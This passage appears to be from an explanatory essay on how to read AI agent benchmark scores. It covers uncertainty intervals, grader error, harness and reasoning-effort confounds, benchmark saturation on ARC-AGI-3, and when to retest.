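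The audit also covers papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them several years old. It doesn't show what companies disclose when they announce a new model's score. A low mark doesn't mean that a result is wrong, because the auditor found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that harnesses automatically record the versions, settings, limits, date, cost and failures of every run.

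When a detail is missing, a reader can calculate the likelihood ratio twice, once assuming the detail favours the claim and once assuming it doesn't. If both results lead to the same decision, the missing detail doesn't affect it. An unexplained detail doesn't necessarily mean that the developer inflated the score. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, most matched closely. However, GPQA is a multiple-choice test, which leaves the publisher of a score far fewer decisions to make than an agent benchmark does.

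### What does 42 out of 77 show?

Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 42 of EverydayBench's 77 tasks, or 54.55%. Seventy-seven tasks are far too few to justify two decimal places. If the tasks are a random sample of similar requests, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 65%.

Forty-two passes are about 1.2 times as likely from an agent with a true success rate of 50% as from one with 60%, a likelihood ratio too small to favor either rate much. They are roughly 300,000 times as likely at 55% as at 80%. The score is therefore very strong evidence that the agent falls well short of 80% by this benchmark's standard, but it is poor evidence about whether the agent succeeds more than half the time.

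The same arithmetic limits comparisons between agents. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each passed 38 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 37. Because all the agents attempted the same tasks, the appropriate test uses only the tasks on which two agents got different results. Even if Opus 5.5 had passed every task that Sonnet 5.5 passed, plus five more, a lead of 5 to 0 would arise by chance about 6% of the time between equally good agents. Opus 5.5's lead over any of these three agents therefore can't be significant at the usual 5% level, whichever tasks each one passed. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33, and Opus 5.5's lead over it is significant only if the two got different results on 17 tasks or fewer.

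Huang and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so the score is very weak evidence of reliability. The agent's pass^5 could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. The single run doesn't widen the interval, which already accounts for the luck of one attempt.

The model judge adds uncertainty that the interval does not include. On 72 parts of finished tasks, the judge agreed with two people about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.63 against 0.64). This is reassuring about the judge, but the disagreement between the two people shows that the scoring is partly a matter of opinion. Nobody has measured how often the final "pass" or "fail" is wrong. If the judge failed 15% of good work and passed 5% of bad work, the correction for grader errors would raise the score to about 62%. If it failed 5% of good work and passed 15% of bad work, the corrected score would be about 49%.

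Many results also lie close to the official pass mark of 85%. Opus 5.5 would pass 58 of its 77 tasks at a mark of 80% but only 26 at 90%, so 32 results fall within five points of the official mark. Its pass rate would be 86% at a mark of 75% and 12% at 95%. When the judge graded the same work five times, a task's score typically varied by about 1.4 points, enough to change whether some of the closest results pass. The ranking of agents hardly changes between marks of 75% and 90%, so the choice of mark affects an agent's reported success rate much more than its rank.

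Two other choices affect how well the score predicts a user's results. When a timeout or crash interrupted an attempt, the researchers reran the task until an attempt finished, but a user would experience the interruption as a failure. They also fixed the mix of tasks. Opus 5.5 passed 9 of 13 tasks that involved building something, but only 12 of 25 product or service comparisons. For someone who mainly wants comparisons, the relevant result is 48%, with an interval from about 30% to 67%.

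The harness comparison in the same paper shows why the settings need checking. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-6 Sol scored 38.96% with Codex and 32.47% with Qwen Code, but Codex ran at high reasoning effort and Qwen Code at medium. At medium effort, Codex scored 28.57%, completing three fewer tasks than Qwen Code. That difference is too small to show which harness is better, and "medium" may not mean the same in both, but the published comparison doesn't establish a lead for Codex.

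Finally, the score describes work that the researchers graded promptly in autumn 2026. A user who acts on the agent's recommendations weeks later should expect worse results, because scores fell in the experiment with delayed grading. With one attempt at each request, these settings and this mix of requests, the agent met a demanding standard about half the time.

### Three ways a score ages

Tasks can change over time, and newer models can overtake the one tested. The benchmark can also stop being useful, either because agents score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them or because its backers withdraw it. These changes affect different claims.

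Drift undermines comparisons between agents tested at different times. It doesn't change what the tested agent did on the day.

A newer model doesn't change an older agent's score, but it can disprove a claim about what AI can't do. For example, the claim that no agent can complete a particular attack becomes false as soon as one does. Such claims therefore need the most recent evidence.

Saturation makes a benchmark less able to measure anything. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a benchmark as an instrument with a limited range: it measures abilities in the middle of the range well and can't tell very weak models from weak ones, or very strong ones from strong ones. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. If 100 tasks are equally hard and the chance of success follows a logistic curve, the standard error of the estimated ability is proportional to

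1 / √(100 × p(1 − p))

where p is the success rate. At 99% the error is five times as large as at 50%. Two agents that score 98% and 99% could be nearly equal or far apart in ability.

The Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two, though this is an informed impression rather than a measured survival rate.

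Faults can also end a benchmark's useful life, as they did when OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Sometimes a benchmark's makers can correct old scores. Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the hardest problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so it now divides old scores on those problems by 0.6, which turns 45% into 75%. This correction assumes that no model got credit for a faulty problem, which is risky for agent benchmarks because agents have passed supposedly broken tasks.

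### ARC-AGI-3: from below 1% to 99.9% in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, have gone out of date faster than those on most benchmarks. When it appeared, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of its environments, while frontier AI systems scored below 1% as of March. The best scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% in the one with richer memory.

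Better models explain only part of this. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6's scores had tripled after the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. A low score in the standard harness was therefore good evidence that the model failed under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that it lacked the ability.

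ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The table gives scores in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Richer harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, and each is the best of six. At maximum effort, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 points.

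All six settings score within about 3 points of each other in the richer harness, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer show whether extra reasoning helps there. The settings span 45 points in the standard harness, and there is still room for a better model to score higher. The benchmark is therefore saturated as a test of what the best available system can do, but it still works for comparing models under equal conditions.

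One of ARC Prize's predictions became outdated just as quickly. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep solving the games in fewer actions than AI systems. In the richer harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The higher score doesn't support every claim made about it. ARC Prize says that saturating ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, written after OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, still gives 62.7% and 99.9% as the scores in dispute. The article calls the richer harness proprietary and inaccessible to rivals. However, ARC Prize documents the approach in an open-source repository, so rivals could submit a model with their own memory features, though they can't use OpenAI's.

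### When should someone test again?

A fixed shelf life, such as six months, would be wrong for many claims. It would have been too long for "AI systems can't solve these games", and it would be pointlessly short for "this agent once solved this game". It makes more sense to retest when something happens that could change the answer:

- The agent changes. A provider can attach an old model name to a new model without notice, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi want every score to carry a run date. A new harness version, time limit or set of tools also calls for a retest.
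- The benchmark changes. After a repair or a replacement of tasks, anyone comparing two agents should run both on the new version.
- Tasks stop working. Once dead tasks could cost an agent about as many points as the lead in question, a comparison with an older score is no longer safe.
- Several agents reach the top. Once the best scores differ by less than the known error rate of the tasks or the grader, a harder benchmark is needed to rank them.
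- A newer agent does clearly better. This calls for a fresh look at every claim about what AI can't do, including claims based on other benchmarks of the same ability.
- The use changes. An agent that worked under supervision on one website needs a new test before it works alone or on another site, even if neither the agent nor the benchmark has changed.

Users can detect many of these changes with a small set of their own tasks. Suppose an agent normally completes about 90% of a user's tasks, and the user runs the same 20 every month. The agent would pass 16 or fewer by chance about one month in eight, so a single result of 16 is no cause for alarm. It would pass 14 or fewer by chance only about once in 90 months, so a result that low is a good reason to find out what has changed.
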